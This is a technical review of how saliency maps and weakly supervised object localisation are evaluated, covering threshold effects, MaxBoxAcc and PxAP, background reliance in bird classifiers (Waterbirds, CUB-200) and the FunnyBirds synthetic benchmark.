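The nearly blank gradient maps behind the S-IB scores probably come from a fixed threshold that was too high for them. Researchers working on weakly supervised object localisation had already run into the same problem. The main study is the conference paper *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, which Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) extended in the journal paper *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They called several years of published progress "illusory" in the conference paper, but wrote more cautiously in the journal version that it may be an overestimate.

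For weakly supervised localisation, researchers train a classifier on class labels alone, compute its map for the correct class and draw a box around the pixels above a threshold. The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of GradCAM, which adds up the last feature maps using the classifier's own final weights. CAM maps often peak on one distinctive part, such as a duck's face. That is a defect if the goal is to find the whole duck, so five later methods change the training to make the network use more of the object:

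- HaS hides random squares of the training photographs.
- ACoL and ADL erase the highest-scoring regions from the feature maps.
- SPG trains extra branches on rough outlines taken from the network's own maps.
- CutMix pastes patches of one photograph into another and mixes their labels.

Between 2016 and 2019, the reported share of CUB-200 photographs with both the right species and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

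### Ducks, feet and water

Choe and colleagues argue that class labels alone can't define this task, however good the classifier is. Their example is a duck on a lake, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Each photograph is divided into 100 patches. In the duck photographs, an average of 50 patches show water and one shows webbed feet. In an equal number of other photographs, an average of 5 patches show water and one shows webbed feet, since some of these photographs are of geese and gulls. A patch of water then has a probability of 50/55 = 0.91 of coming from a duck photograph, while a patch of feet has a probability of only 0.5, so any threshold low enough to mark the feet also marks the water.

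Choe and colleagues prove a general version of this. When each patch's score is the exact probability of the class given that patch, a threshold can reproduce the object mask only if every kind of object patch predicts the class at least as well as every kind of background patch. Class labels aren't enough to check this condition, because they don't identify which patches are object.

One remedy is to add photographs of lakes without ducks. If the other photographs had 75 patches of water on average, the probability for water would fall to 50/125 = 0.4, below that of the feet. CUB-200 has no such photographs, since every image contains a bird. Choe and colleagues suspect that localisation works poorly on CUB-200 because the network only has to tell birds apart, and so relies on parts of them.

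For an explanation, marking the water is no mistake if the classifier has learned to rely on it.

### How boxes get in through the threshold

When class labels don't determine where an object ends, the threshold often has. CAM marks pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, and CutMix uses 15%. The HaS paper describes choosing a threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", which means someone looked at where the objects were. SPG's threshold came from a grid search, and several papers compared settings on the test images. Each of these choices uses information about object locations, although the methods supposedly learn only from class labels.

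A fixed threshold can also raise a method's score when its maps haven't improved. Suppose one map gives a duck's face a value of 1 and its body 0.15, while another gives the body 0.3. At a threshold of 0.2, the first map yields a small box around the face and the second a box around the whole duck. At 0.1, the boxes are identical. Choe and colleagues found this pattern in real maps. HaS and ACoL spread the values over more of the body than CAM did, but the boxes were about equally good when each method used its best threshold.

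### MaxBoxAcc and PxAP

They therefore proposed two scores that don't depend on a threshold chosen in advance. MaxBoxAcc is for datasets with boxes:

1. Rescale each map so that its values run from 0 to 1.
2. Pick a threshold τ and mark every pixel at or above it.
3. Find the largest connected group of marked pixels and draw the tightest box around it.
4. Count a hit if this box and the annotated box have an IoU of at least 0.5. The share of photographs with a hit is the box accuracy at τ.
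5. Repeat this for many values of τ and report the highest box accuracy.

Suppose the box around a gull covers 3,000 pixels and the box around its head covers 300. If the map marks only the head at τ = 0.5, the IoU is 0.1 and the photograph counts as a miss. If lowering τ to 0.1 makes the same map mark the whole bird, the photograph counts as a hit. All photographs share one threshold, so a method does well only if that value suits most of them.

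The box depends only on the outermost marked pixels, so a thin diagonal line between opposite corners of the annotated box would score perfectly despite having a very low IoU with an object mask. A newer version, MaxBoxAccV2, uses every connected group instead of only the largest and averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

PxAP (pixel average precision) is for datasets with masks. It uses the same formula as average precision, but pools the pixels of all photographs before computing precision and recall. Rescaling one photograph's map can therefore change PxAP, because a pixel with a value of 0.6 in one photograph ranks above a pixel with a value of 0.5 in another. The journal version computes PxAP for each class and averages the results (mPxAP).

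MaxBoxAcc still uses location labels, since it picks τ with the test boxes, but it does so for every method. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much such labels raise accuracy. CAM with a ResNet-50 has a box accuracy of 69.20% on CUB-200 when annotated boxes guide the choice of both model and threshold. The accuracy falls to 22.79% when the boxes come from selective search, an older program that proposes them by merging similar regions. Choosing the model by class labels gives at most 32.99%.

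### CUB-200 under equal tuning

To tune every method equally, Choe and colleagues collected 1,000 new bird photographs from Flickr, five per species, and drew boxes on them. For each combination of method and backbone, they trained networks with 30 randomly chosen settings on the usual training photographs and picked the best setting using the new ones. They used the CUB-200 test photographs only for the final score. These experiments and the same ones on two other datasets took about 9,000 hours of GPU time.

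They added two comparisons. One is a blob in the centre of the frame that fades evenly in all directions and involves no network at all. The other, which they call the few-shot baseline, uses the 1,000 annotated photographs for training instead of tuning. It learns to label the pixels inside each box as foreground, without having to tell one species from another. These are the averages over three backbones (VGG, Inception and ResNet-50), in percent:

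| | MaxBoxAcc (conference version) | mPxAP (journal version) |
|---|---|---|
| CAM (2016) | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| HaS (2017) | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| ACoL (2018) | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| SPG (2018) | 66.0 | 69.4 |
| ADL (2019) | 70.8 | 69.6 |
| CutMix (2019) | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| Centred blob | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| Few-shot baseline | 92.0 | 85.0 |

Averaged across backbones, the best method beats CAM by 2 points of MaxBoxAcc, and none beats it on mPxAP. But results differ widely between backbones. HaS gains 5.2 points of MaxBoxAcc with VGG and 4.9 with the ResNet-50, but loses 4.4 with Inception, so a paper that tested only one backbone could have reported either a clear improvement or a clear failure.

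The centred blob finds 59.7% of the birds, only 9 points fewer than CAM, which needed the annotated photographs to reach its score. With the ResNet-50, 66% of the randomly chosen settings on CUB-200 did worse than the blob.

The few-shot baseline did best by a wide margin, reaching a MaxBoxAcc of 92.4% with one or two annotated photographs per species. An exception is VGG, where ADL's mPxAP of 77.3 is slightly higher than the baseline's 76.6. Choe and colleagues conclude that a few annotated photographs are probably better used to train a model than to tune one.

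The journal version also repeats the comparison with a different normalisation, dividing each map by its maximum without first setting its minimum to zero. CutMix's mPxAP on CUB-200 rises from 69.8 to 73.4, moving it from 1.0 point below CAM to 1.1 points above. This small change helps CutMix more than any of the five methods improved on CAM on average. Normalisation can also depend on annotations. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) proposes a normalisation based on a percentile of the map's values, and selects that percentile using annotated photographs.

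Newer methods localise objects better than CAM. *Discriminative Sampling of Proposals in Self-Supervised Transformers for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) lists CUB-200 MaxBoxAcc scores of 73.2% for CAM, 87.7% for TS-CAM, 92.4% for F-CAM and 97.0% for its own method. This last method learns its map from rough outlines produced by a transformer trained without labels. Its maps locate birds very well, but they don't necessarily show what a species classifier used.

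### Localisation scores and saliency methods

The five methods that Choe and colleagues tested against CAM all change how the network trains, so the maps they compared come from different classifiers. A wider map may mean that the network learned to use more of the bird. The six methods in the S-IB scores are post-hoc, so for a given trained classifier, differences between their maps come only from the methods and their processing. A finding that ADL doesn't beat CAM therefore doesn't show whether GradCAM++ explains a classifier better than GradCAM.

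The localisation scores are also only weakly related to classification accuracy. ADL has the highest average MaxBoxAcc on CUB-200, but its networks' classification accuracy was only 36.4%. HaS has nearly the same MaxBoxAcc and reached 71.8%. In the conference version, Choe and colleagues kept the checkpoint of each network that localised best, often one from early in training. They later recommended using the final checkpoint, because the early peaks are mostly noise.

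The need for equal tuning does carry over. If one saliency method gets a threshold that suits it and another doesn't, the difference in their overlap scores reflects the thresholds as much as the methods. A centred blob's score is also worth reporting next to any overlap score for a dataset of centred animals.

The journal version also applies the protocol to some post-hoc methods, but on OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs, rather than CUB-200. Averaged over three backbones, mPxAP is 54.8 for plain saliency, 54.2 for Guided Backpropagation and 57.5 for Integrated Gradients, compared with 60.5 for CAM and 46.7 for the blob. On this evidence, gradient maps aren't far behind CAM at finding objects, even though a column of nearly blank maps makes them look much worse.

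But Choe and colleagues first blurred these gradient maps with a kernel size of 127, more than half the width of a photograph at the usual 224-pixel input size. They chose this value because heavier blurring improved localisation on annotated photographs. Blurring fills the gaps between scattered dots, which helps the maps match a solid object, but the extra pixels it marks come from the blur rather than the classifier.

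### Letting SAM2 draw the outline

Somani and Prasad process saliency maps much more heavily, using them to prompt SAM2, a segmentation model that outlines whatever object a user points to. They first combine the maps of several methods, giving more weight to maps that are concentrated and agree with the others. The highest-valued pixels of the combined map become foreground points and the lowest 10% become background points. SAM2 then returns a mask.

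On PASCAL VOC these masks reach an mIoU of 78.4%, close to the 79.4% of a segmentation network trained on human masks. Somani and Prasad attribute this to SAM2's ability to correct and extend noisy cues, not to the quality of the maps. They found that GradCAM alone covered only 50–60% of SAM2's masks on PASCAL VOC. For LIME and SHAP, often 30% or more of the marked area lay outside the masks.

They also report that combining the maps beats the best single method by at least 5 points, and conclude that SAM2 alone doesn't explain the gain. This does show that better prompts produce better masks. On CUB-200, too, prompts from different saliency methods led SAM2 to produce visibly different outlines of the same bird. But they don't report a run where SAM2 is prompted without a classifier, for example with a single point in the centre of the frame. In a photograph of one bird, that point would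 often land on the bird, and it might be enough of a prompt. Without this control, it's hard to tell how much of the 78.4% the classifier contributed.

Somani and Prasad's scores for the maps without SAM2 are also far from the S-IB scores on CUB-200. GradCAM has an IoU of 0.70 and Integrated Gradients 0.66, compared with S-IB scores of 0.54 and 0.41. The order also differs, with Integrated Gradients above ScoreCAM (0.56). This comparison assumes that Somani and Prasad average IoU over object and background. They don't define the score, but on PASCAL VOC they report an IoU of 0.70 for GradCAM and a coverage of 50–60%. The IoU for the object alone can't be higher than the share of the object that the map covers, so they most likely used a two-class average, unless they used different thresholds for IoU and coverage.

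The choice of threshold could explain much of the difference. Somani and Prasad describe their threshold only as "suitable", but their diagram shows Otsu's method, which sets a separate threshold for each map at the value that best splits its pixels into two groups. This would help Integrated Gradients most, because a high fixed threshold leaves its maps almost blank. The classifiers may also differ. Somani and Prasad used a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose categories include only some of the 200 species.

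### Training the classifier with boxes

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) keep the saliency method fixed and change the classifier. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, they propose Box-Guided Evidence Routing, which adds a small gate after the last feature maps. The gate gives each grid cell a value between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the feature maps by these values before it classifies the photograph. They train the gate with the annotated boxes to give high values inside the box and low values outside. They compute GradCAM on the feature maps before the gate, so the training never optimises the GradCAM map directly.

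With a ResNet-50, this raises GradCAM's MaxBoxAccV2 from 58.4% to 71.5% on CUB-200 and from 75.7% to 83.2% on Stanford Dogs. Classification accuracy hardly changes (74.9% to 74.8% on CUB-200, 88.0% to 87.8% on Stanford Dogs). Training GradCAM-like maps to match the boxes directly gives a higher MaxBoxAccV2 on CUB-200, 76.9%, but lowers classification accuracy to 73.7%.

They also compared four saliency methods on 500 CUB-200 photographs. HiResCAM is a variant of GradCAM that doesn't average the gradients over the grid.

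| MaxBoxAccV2, in percent | Ordinary training | Gate trained with boxes | Map trained with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 59.3 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 60.2 | 73.6 | 80.4 |
| HiResCAM | 59.3 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 59.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

With ordinary training, these four methods differ by at most 1.2 points. Training the gate with boxes adds more than 13 points to each. A reader who saw 59% in one paper and 73% in another could easily credit the saliency method for a gain that came from the boxes.

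In one control on CUB-200, each photograph got the box of a different photograph, and MaxBoxAccV2 still rose to 61.9%, about a quarter of the full gain. The swapped boxes carry information only about where birds usually are and how large they usually are. In another control, Liang and colleagues trained the gate with the correct boxes but let the classifier ignore it, and the score was 68.3%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the changes that training the gate makes to the feature maps.

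On Swin-T, a vision transformer, the score rose from 28.0% to 89.6%, mostly because GradCAM gets its weights from gradients that pass through the gate on their way back to the feature maps. When Liang and colleagues blocked this path without changing the predictions, the score fell to 25.6%, lower than with ordinary training. The original maps also had a correlation of 0.91 with the gate, so they were mostly copies of the outline it had learned from the boxes. On the ResNet-50, the same test lowered the score only from 71.5% to 71.2%.

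Even there, the higher score doesn't mean the classifier had stopped relying on the background. With ordinary training, the most salient pixel already lay inside the box in 96.6% of the photographs, and 79% of the total saliency fell inside it. The maps were mostly in the right place but often gave a box of the wrong size. Liang and colleagues also added noise and blur to the background of 1,000 photographs, and the classifier trained with boxes got 72.0% of them right, compared with 71.1% for the ordinary one. When the noise and blur were on the bird instead, the two classifiers got 2.1% and 4.8% right. Both differences suggest that the classifier trained with boxes relied slightly more on the bird, but they are small next to a gain of 13 points in MaxBoxAccV2. Liang and colleagues also caution that better overlap doesn't establish what the classifier relies on.

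## Bird classifiers that use the background

People tend to photograph gulls near water and woodpeckers on trees, so a classifier trained on such photographs can learn the surroundings along with the bird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem with a dataset called Waterbirds, which they built by using the object masks to cut birds out of CUB-200 photographs.

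### Waterbirds

Waterbirds has two classes instead of 200 species. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a photograph of water (ocean or a lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each class is on water and half on land.

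They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way until it classified every training photograph correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene. The average is still high because it weights the combinations by their share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2%. With the same weights, a classifier that used only the scene would average about 95% while getting every bird in an unusual scene wrong. The ResNet-50 did better than that, so it must have used both the bird and the scene.

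Small changes in training can shift this balance a lot. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. When they used group DRO, which minimises the error on whichever group does worst, and again stopped early, the figures were 93.2% and 86.0%. The two networks have the same architecture and nearly the same average accuracy. But when bird and scene disagree, the first network's predictions nearly always match the scene in its worst group, while the second's usually match the bird. An overlap score still favours the same saliency map for both networks.

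### How a faithful map of the scene would score

A classifier could instead use only the scene in the same 100-pixel photograph, where the bird fills 20 pixels. A faithful map then marks the 80 background pixels and none of the bird. It disagrees with the object mask at every pixel, so its pixel accuracy and mIoU are both 0. Its object-class AP is 0.20, the same as for a uniform map. A map that traces the bird still gets a perfect score on all three measures.

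If the classifier uses only a patch of water that covers 30 pixels, the faithful map gets the other 50 background pixels right. Pixel accuracy rises to 0.50 and mIoU to 0.25, still well below the blank map's 0.80 and 0.40. If the classifier uses the bird and the whole scene equally, the faithful map marks everything, and its pixel accuracy is 0.20 and its mIoU 0.10. A researcher who used these scores to choose a saliency method would prefer one that doesn't show the network's use of the scene.

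### Do ordinary species classifiers use the background?

Waterbirds exaggerates the link between bird and scene. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* studies classifiers trained on the original CUB-200 photographs to recognize all 200 species. Their backbones were ConvNeXts pretrained on ImageNet and vision transformers pretrained with DINOv2, a method that needs no labels. In the first experiment the backbones stayed frozen, so training changed only the final layer.

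The researchers tested each classifier on the original test photographs and on the Waterbirds versions of the same birds. They then blanked out the background in both sets, using outlines from a segmentation network. These are the accuracies for the 200 species, in percent:

| | Original | Original, background removed | New scene | New scene, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 86.6 | 78.6 | 55.8 | 67.1 |
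| ConvNeXt-B | 88.0 | 77.5 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 88.1 | 78.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| ViT-S | 88.3 | 82.3 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| ViT-B | 89.2 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| ViT-L | 89.8 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 85.6 |

The ViT-L loses less than 1 point when the background is removed, so it can recognise nearly all of these birds without their surroundings. It loses 9 points when the background is replaced, so a classifier that doesn't need the background may still be misled by a wrong one. The ConvNeXts lose 8 to 10 points when the background is removed and 21 to 31 when it is replaced.

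Editing the photographs probably caused part of these losses. With the background removed, both sets should show the same birds on the same blank surface, yet accuracy is 3 to 11 points lower for the birds that came from Waterbirds. Cutting and pasting may have damaged the images of the birds. The segmentation network also outlined the pasted birds less accurately, which lowers the last column but not the third. For the ViT-B, the unexplained gap is 4.7 points, compared with a total loss of 12.6 points in the new scenes. The background still has a clear effect on accuracy, but it is smaller than the raw losses.

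Blank backgrounds are also unfamiliar to a network trained on ordinary photographs, so the researchers trained networks on photographs with the background removed, this time adjusting all layers. On CUB-200, this raised the ViT-B's accuracy from 89.4% with ordinary training to 91.4%, and the ConvNeXt-B's from 89.6% to 90.3%. The bird alone therefore contains enough information to tell the species apart. Ordinary classifiers still use the background because nothing in their training discourages it.

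*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, reports that a DINOv2-pretrained ViT-B with a frozen backbone falls from 89.2% accuracy on the original photographs to 76.6% in the new scenes. Training all layers raises accuracy on the original photographs to 91.6% but lowers it to 68.4% in the new scenes. Choosing between the two by accuracy on the original test set would therefore select the classifier that depends more on the background.

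On the two-class Waterbirds task, the same kind of network with all layers trained classifies 95.8% of the worst group correctly. Results on this task can't be carried over to a species classifier, because a backbone that learns to separate ducks from sparrows against almost any background may still learn to use the background when choosing between two sparrows.

### Background information at the bird's location

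A classifier may rely on the background even when its saliency map lies entirely on the bird, because the last-layer cells over the bird may also contain information about what is behind it, such as a lake.

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* contains a direct test of this. In "early masking", the network never receives the background pixels. In "late masking", it processes the whole photograph, but the final feature maps are set to zero everywhere outside the bird before classification. These are the results for a ViT-B with all layers trained that classifies from the average of its patches alone, without the class token:

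| | Original birds | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.1 | 67.7 |
| Late masking | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| Early masking | 91.5 | 89.2 |

With late masking, accuracy still falls by about 6 points in the new scenes, even though the final layer receives only the cells over the bird, compared with about 2 points with early masking. A GradCAM map of the masked features in the late version could mark only the bird, to within the resolution of the grid, and score well against the mask. The map would correctly show which cells the final layer used, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the background had no influence.

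Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured where in the network this happens. They ran each Waterbirds photograph through the classifier twice, once as it was and once with the scene removed or swapped. At one layer at a time, they replaced the values at the background locations with those from the second run and let the first run continue. If z is the logit of the original prediction, the share of the background's effect that this undoes is

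W = [z(original) − z(after replacement)] / [z(original) − z(without the scene)]

A value near 1 means the scene still acts through the background locations at that layer. A value near 0 means changing those locations no longer helps, presumably because the information has spread elsewhere. Wang and Lu found that W fell to a low value and stayed there in 90.8% of cases with a ResNet-50 and 93.1% with a ViT-B/16. The drop typically came about 60% of the way through the network. They included only photographs where removing the scene lowered the logit, so these percentages don't measure how often classifiers use the scene.

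GradCAM, GradCAM++ and ScoreCAM usually take their feature maps from the last layer, well past that point. Even if the weights on the feature maps are exactly right, a saliency map that marks the bird doesn't show that the classifier used the bird.

Ordinary training still produces classifiers with this weakness. Averaged over the two backbones, Wang and Lu's ordinary classifiers correctly identified 96.8% of the Waterbirds test photographs overall, but only 75.8% in the group with the lowest accuracy.

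### Noise on the object or the background

The noise tests on RIVAL10 are another way to measure reliance on the background. Moayeri and colleagues ran them at seven noise levels with ten repetitions per photograph, or about 350,000 trials per classifier. All the classifiers were at least 90% accurate on clean photographs, so the differences between their results don't simply reflect differences in overall accuracy.

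On average, noise on the object did more damage than noise on the background, but this depended strongly on the class. For birds and ships, several networks were often more sensitive to background noise. Standard vision transformers depended mainly on the object in all the classes, but they relied on it less when their patches were larger. This is relevant to the ViT-B/32 in the S-IB scores, which uses the larger of the two patch sizes tested, 32×32.

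The overlap between GradCAM maps and masks varied much more between classes than between networks. The overlap may therefore reflect some of the class differences, although it also depends on the size and shape of the objects.

Liang and colleagues' test with noise and blur on CUB-200 gives their ordinary ResNet-50 a relative foreground sensitivity of 0.87 by Moayeri and colleagues' formula, close to the maximum of 1. But on fine-grained photographs, noise and blur may make a classifier look less dependent on the background than it is, because they can leave most of the useful background information in place. Blurring removes the streaks that identify a sparrow but leaves a lake blue. Pasting in a different background tests the classifier's dependence on it more directly.

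### Classifiers that need only part of the bird

The opposite mismatch occurs when the classifier uses only a small part of the object. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. GradCAM's maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala" on the same photograph are nearly identical, and both cover the body. The blue body raises both logits, so it does little to explain why the classifier chose one species over the other.

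To explain that choice, Finer-CAM takes each feature map's weight for the predicted species and subtracts its weight for the similar one:

α = α(blue grosbeak) − γ × α(grandala)

The method is ordinary GradCAM when γ = 0. Zhang and colleagues use γ = 0.6 by default and average over the three most similar species, which gives the blue body less weight and makes the wings stand out.

Both maps can be faithful because they show different effects. The body raises the logit for "blue grosbeak", and the wing separates it from the grandala. The first map scores higher against an object mask because the body is bigger, which has nothing to do with either effect.

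Zhang and colleagues measured how much small regions matter by masking the most salient pixels and recording how much more the confidence fell for the correct species than for the most similar one. Their classifier was a linear layer on a frozen CLIP backbone. On CUB-200, masking the top 5% of GradCAM's pixels produced a difference of 0.101, and masking the top 10% raised it only to 0.113. With Finer-CAM the values were 0.112 and 0.121. Most of the effect therefore came from 5% of the photograph, less than a quarter of the area that a typical CUB-200 bird fills. Even if that 5% lay entirely on the bird, a map of it alone would have an mIoU of about 0.52.

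This experiment shows that a small area matters, but it doesn't identify the body part. *Human-Understandable Decision Making for Visual Recognition* (2021) describes a classifier that learns an importance weight for each of five regions in CUB-200 photographs: the legs, tail and beak together; the back and wings; the belly and breast; the neck and crown; and the background. In one training setting, the weight for the legs, tail and beak was almost zero. The paper also tests the weights by measuring accuracy as it adds and removes the important regions. This classifier was built around such regions, so its weights may not reflect which regions a standard ResNet-50 uses. Researchers can get firmer answers from synthetic birds, whose parts they can remove cleanly.

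### When a mask is a fair check

Defenders of overlap scores can accept all of this and still use masks. If experiments show that a particular classifier depends mainly on the object, then a map that lies mostly outside the object is probably wrong.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compares a diffusion classifier with a baseline classifier. The diffusion classifier uses an image generator to try to reconstruct the photograph with a text prompt for each class, then chooses the prompt with the smallest total error over all pixels. Maps show that this error is concentrated in the background. These maps come close to showing the decision itself, although the choice depends on how the errors differ between prompts. When the background was removed, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell to 81.30%, while the baseline's stayed about the same, at 97.14%. A saliency map that highlights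 the background would therefore be suspicious for the baseline but quite believable for the diffusion classifier.

Some evidence also suggests that the background causes fewer errors than people often assume. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested CLIP on CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs split into easy and hard sets meant to differ in background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. The researchers attributed only 6.23% of the errors on the easy set and 7.26% on the hard set to the background, and far more to confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

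They got those figures by comparing saliency maps with masks, so the figures are reliable only if the maps are. Their method groups similar patches, hides each group from the network and measures how much the match with the class name weakens. It did better on Insertion and Deletion than the seven established methods they compared it with, which is some reason to trust it. Without such a test, it would be circular to use the maps as evidence that the classifier uses the object, and then use that conclusion to justify scoring the maps by how well they match the object.

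Agarwal and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the backgrounds directly. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing model may have altered the objects too, so the average probably overstates the effect of the background. Such alterations are less likely to explain the differences between classes, and because of those differences, one figure for a whole dataset can't justify using masks for every class.

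Before scoring saliency maps against a mask, researchers should therefore test their classifier on images with replaced backgrounds and report the results by class. They also need a control for damage from the editing. The ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge provides one by pasting each object onto a background from the same class and onto one from a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the background. For a ViT-B with DINOv2 pretraining, Aniraj and colleagues report 93.1% accuracy with same-class backgrounds and 87.1% with random-class backgrounds, a gap of 6 points.

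If the gap is small, the useful score is precision, the share of marked pixels that lie on the object. Two-class mIoU also penalises a map for leaving out parts of the bird, even though tests of the background can't show that the classifier used those parts. In the 100-pixel example, the map of the head has a precision of 1 but an mIoU of 0.52. A low precision is then a reason to inspect the map, preferably by altering the background in that photograph and seeing whether the logit changes.

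Aniraj and colleagues built a network in which part of this condition holds by design. Its first stage selects useful regions from the whole photograph, and its second stage classifies the bird from those regions alone. Without human masks, it is about 90% accurate on CUB-200 and 86% in the new scenes. If a saliency map for the second stage marks a pixel outside the selected regions, the map is certainly wrong. The right mask for this check is the network's own selection, which may include a branch or leave out a tail. The background can still influence the result by affecting which regions the first stage selects.

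## FunnyBirds: synthetic birds whose important parts are known

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-rendered birds because nobody can remove the beak from a photographed bird without disturbing the rest of the picture. The dataset has 50 invented species, and the program that renders them can render any bird again without its beak, wings or tail. The resulting change in a classifier's output measures the missing part's importance, which a faithful saliency map should match.

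### How the birds are built

The program builds every bird by adding a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail to the same neutral body. Hesse and colleagues designed 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 6 kinds of wings, 4 kinds of feet and 9 tails. These allow 2,592 combinations, from which they randomly chose 50 as the species. The program also varies the viewpoint and lighting and scatters random objects in the background. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

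When all five parts are missing, a classifier can't identify the species better than chance, so the background and body contain no information that distinguishes species. But covering the body still increases a saliency map's overlap with a mask of the whole bird.

A classifier trained only on complete birds might make strange predictions for one without a beak, so Hesse and colleagues removed a random number of parts from the birds in half the training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training treats all those species as equally correct.

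A classifier doesn't necessarily use every part that defines a species. Wings and tails alone form 54 combinations, enough to identify roughly 40% of the species in an average draw of 50, and for those species a classifier could ignore the beak. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label when the data are made from those that influence the model. Building ground truth into the data helps because the design allows parts to be removed cleanly, and removing them shows what the classifier responds to.

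### A bird with five parts

The renderer records which part each pixel belongs to. Hesse and colleagues convert a saliency map into part scores by widening each part's region slightly to include its edges, then adding up the saliency inside it. A part counts as important if it has more than t% of the map's total saliency. They set t automatically to best balance finding the important parts against marking unimportant ones as important.

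In this made-up example, the logit for the correct species is 10 when the bird is complete. The wide map spreads over the whole bird, and the beak map is concentrated on the beak.

| | Logit after removal | Measured importance | Wide map, share of saliency | Beak map, share of saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10% | 55% |
| Wings | 7.0 | 3.0 | 40% | 25% |
| Tail | 8.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 10% |
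| Feet | 9.2 | 0.8 | 4% | 3% |
| Eyes | 9.7 | 0.3 | 1% | 1% |
| Background cube | 10.0 | 0 | 6% | 0% |
| Background ball | 10.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

(The remaining saliency falls on the body and the empty background.)

With t at 2%, both maps mark the beak, wings, tail and feet as important, and the wide map also marks the cube. Hesse and colleagues run six tests on such results:

- **Controlled synthetic data check.** Some sets of parts are enough to identify the species. The score is the share of such a set that the map marks, using the set that fits the map best. If the beak and tail are enough here, both maps score 1, while a map that marked only the beak would score 0.5. The test leaves out misclassified birds.
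- **Preservation check.** The program removes every bird part that the map doesn't mark, which here means the eyes. The prediction should stay the same.
- **Deletion check.** The program removes every part that the map marks. About 17 of the 50 species have the same eyes, so a bird with only its eyes left should get a different prediction.
- **Distractibility.** A part or background object is unimportant if its removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. The score is the share of unimportant items that the map leaves unmarked. The eyes, cube and ball are unimportant here, so the beak map scores 1 and the wide map 0.67.
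- **Single deletion.** The order of the part scores should match the order of the measured importances.
- **Target sensitivity.** The tester picks one species that shares, say, only the beak and feet with this bird, and another that shares only the wings and tail. The beak and feet should get more saliency in the map for the species that has them than in the map for the other, and likewise for the wings and tail.

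The formula for single deletion uses Spearman's rank correlation ρ, averaged over the N test images:

SD = ½ + (1/2N) Σₙ ρₙ

The measured order in the example is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the beak map has the same order, so ρ = 1 and SD = 1. The wide map ranks the wings first, the tail second and the beak third. The beak is two places off, and the wings and tail are each one place off. With d for the difference in rank,

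ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

so SD = 0.85. The wide map would probably match a mask of the whole bird better, but it does worse on both distractibility and single deletion.

Random part scores would give an SD of 0.5 on average. A uniform map, with the same value everywhere, might score higher. Part scores are sums, so a uniform map ranks the parts by size, which would raise its SD if large parts also tend to matter more to the classifier. The published results don't include a uniform map, so the size of this effect is unclear.

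### Integrated Gradients against GradCAM

Hesse and colleagues tested only two of the six methods compared on real photographs, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM. The completeness score in the table combines the first four tests, with distractibility counting for half. The last column averages the other three.

| Backbone | Method | Completeness | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
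| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | GradCAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | GradCAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Integrated Gradients is clearly ahead on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and the two methods are practically tied on VGG16. When Hesse and colleagues trained the networks a second time, the average for Integrated Gradients changed by less than 0.01 on VGG16 and ResNet-50 and by 0.035 on ViT-B/16. The larger gaps are therefore unlikely to be noise.

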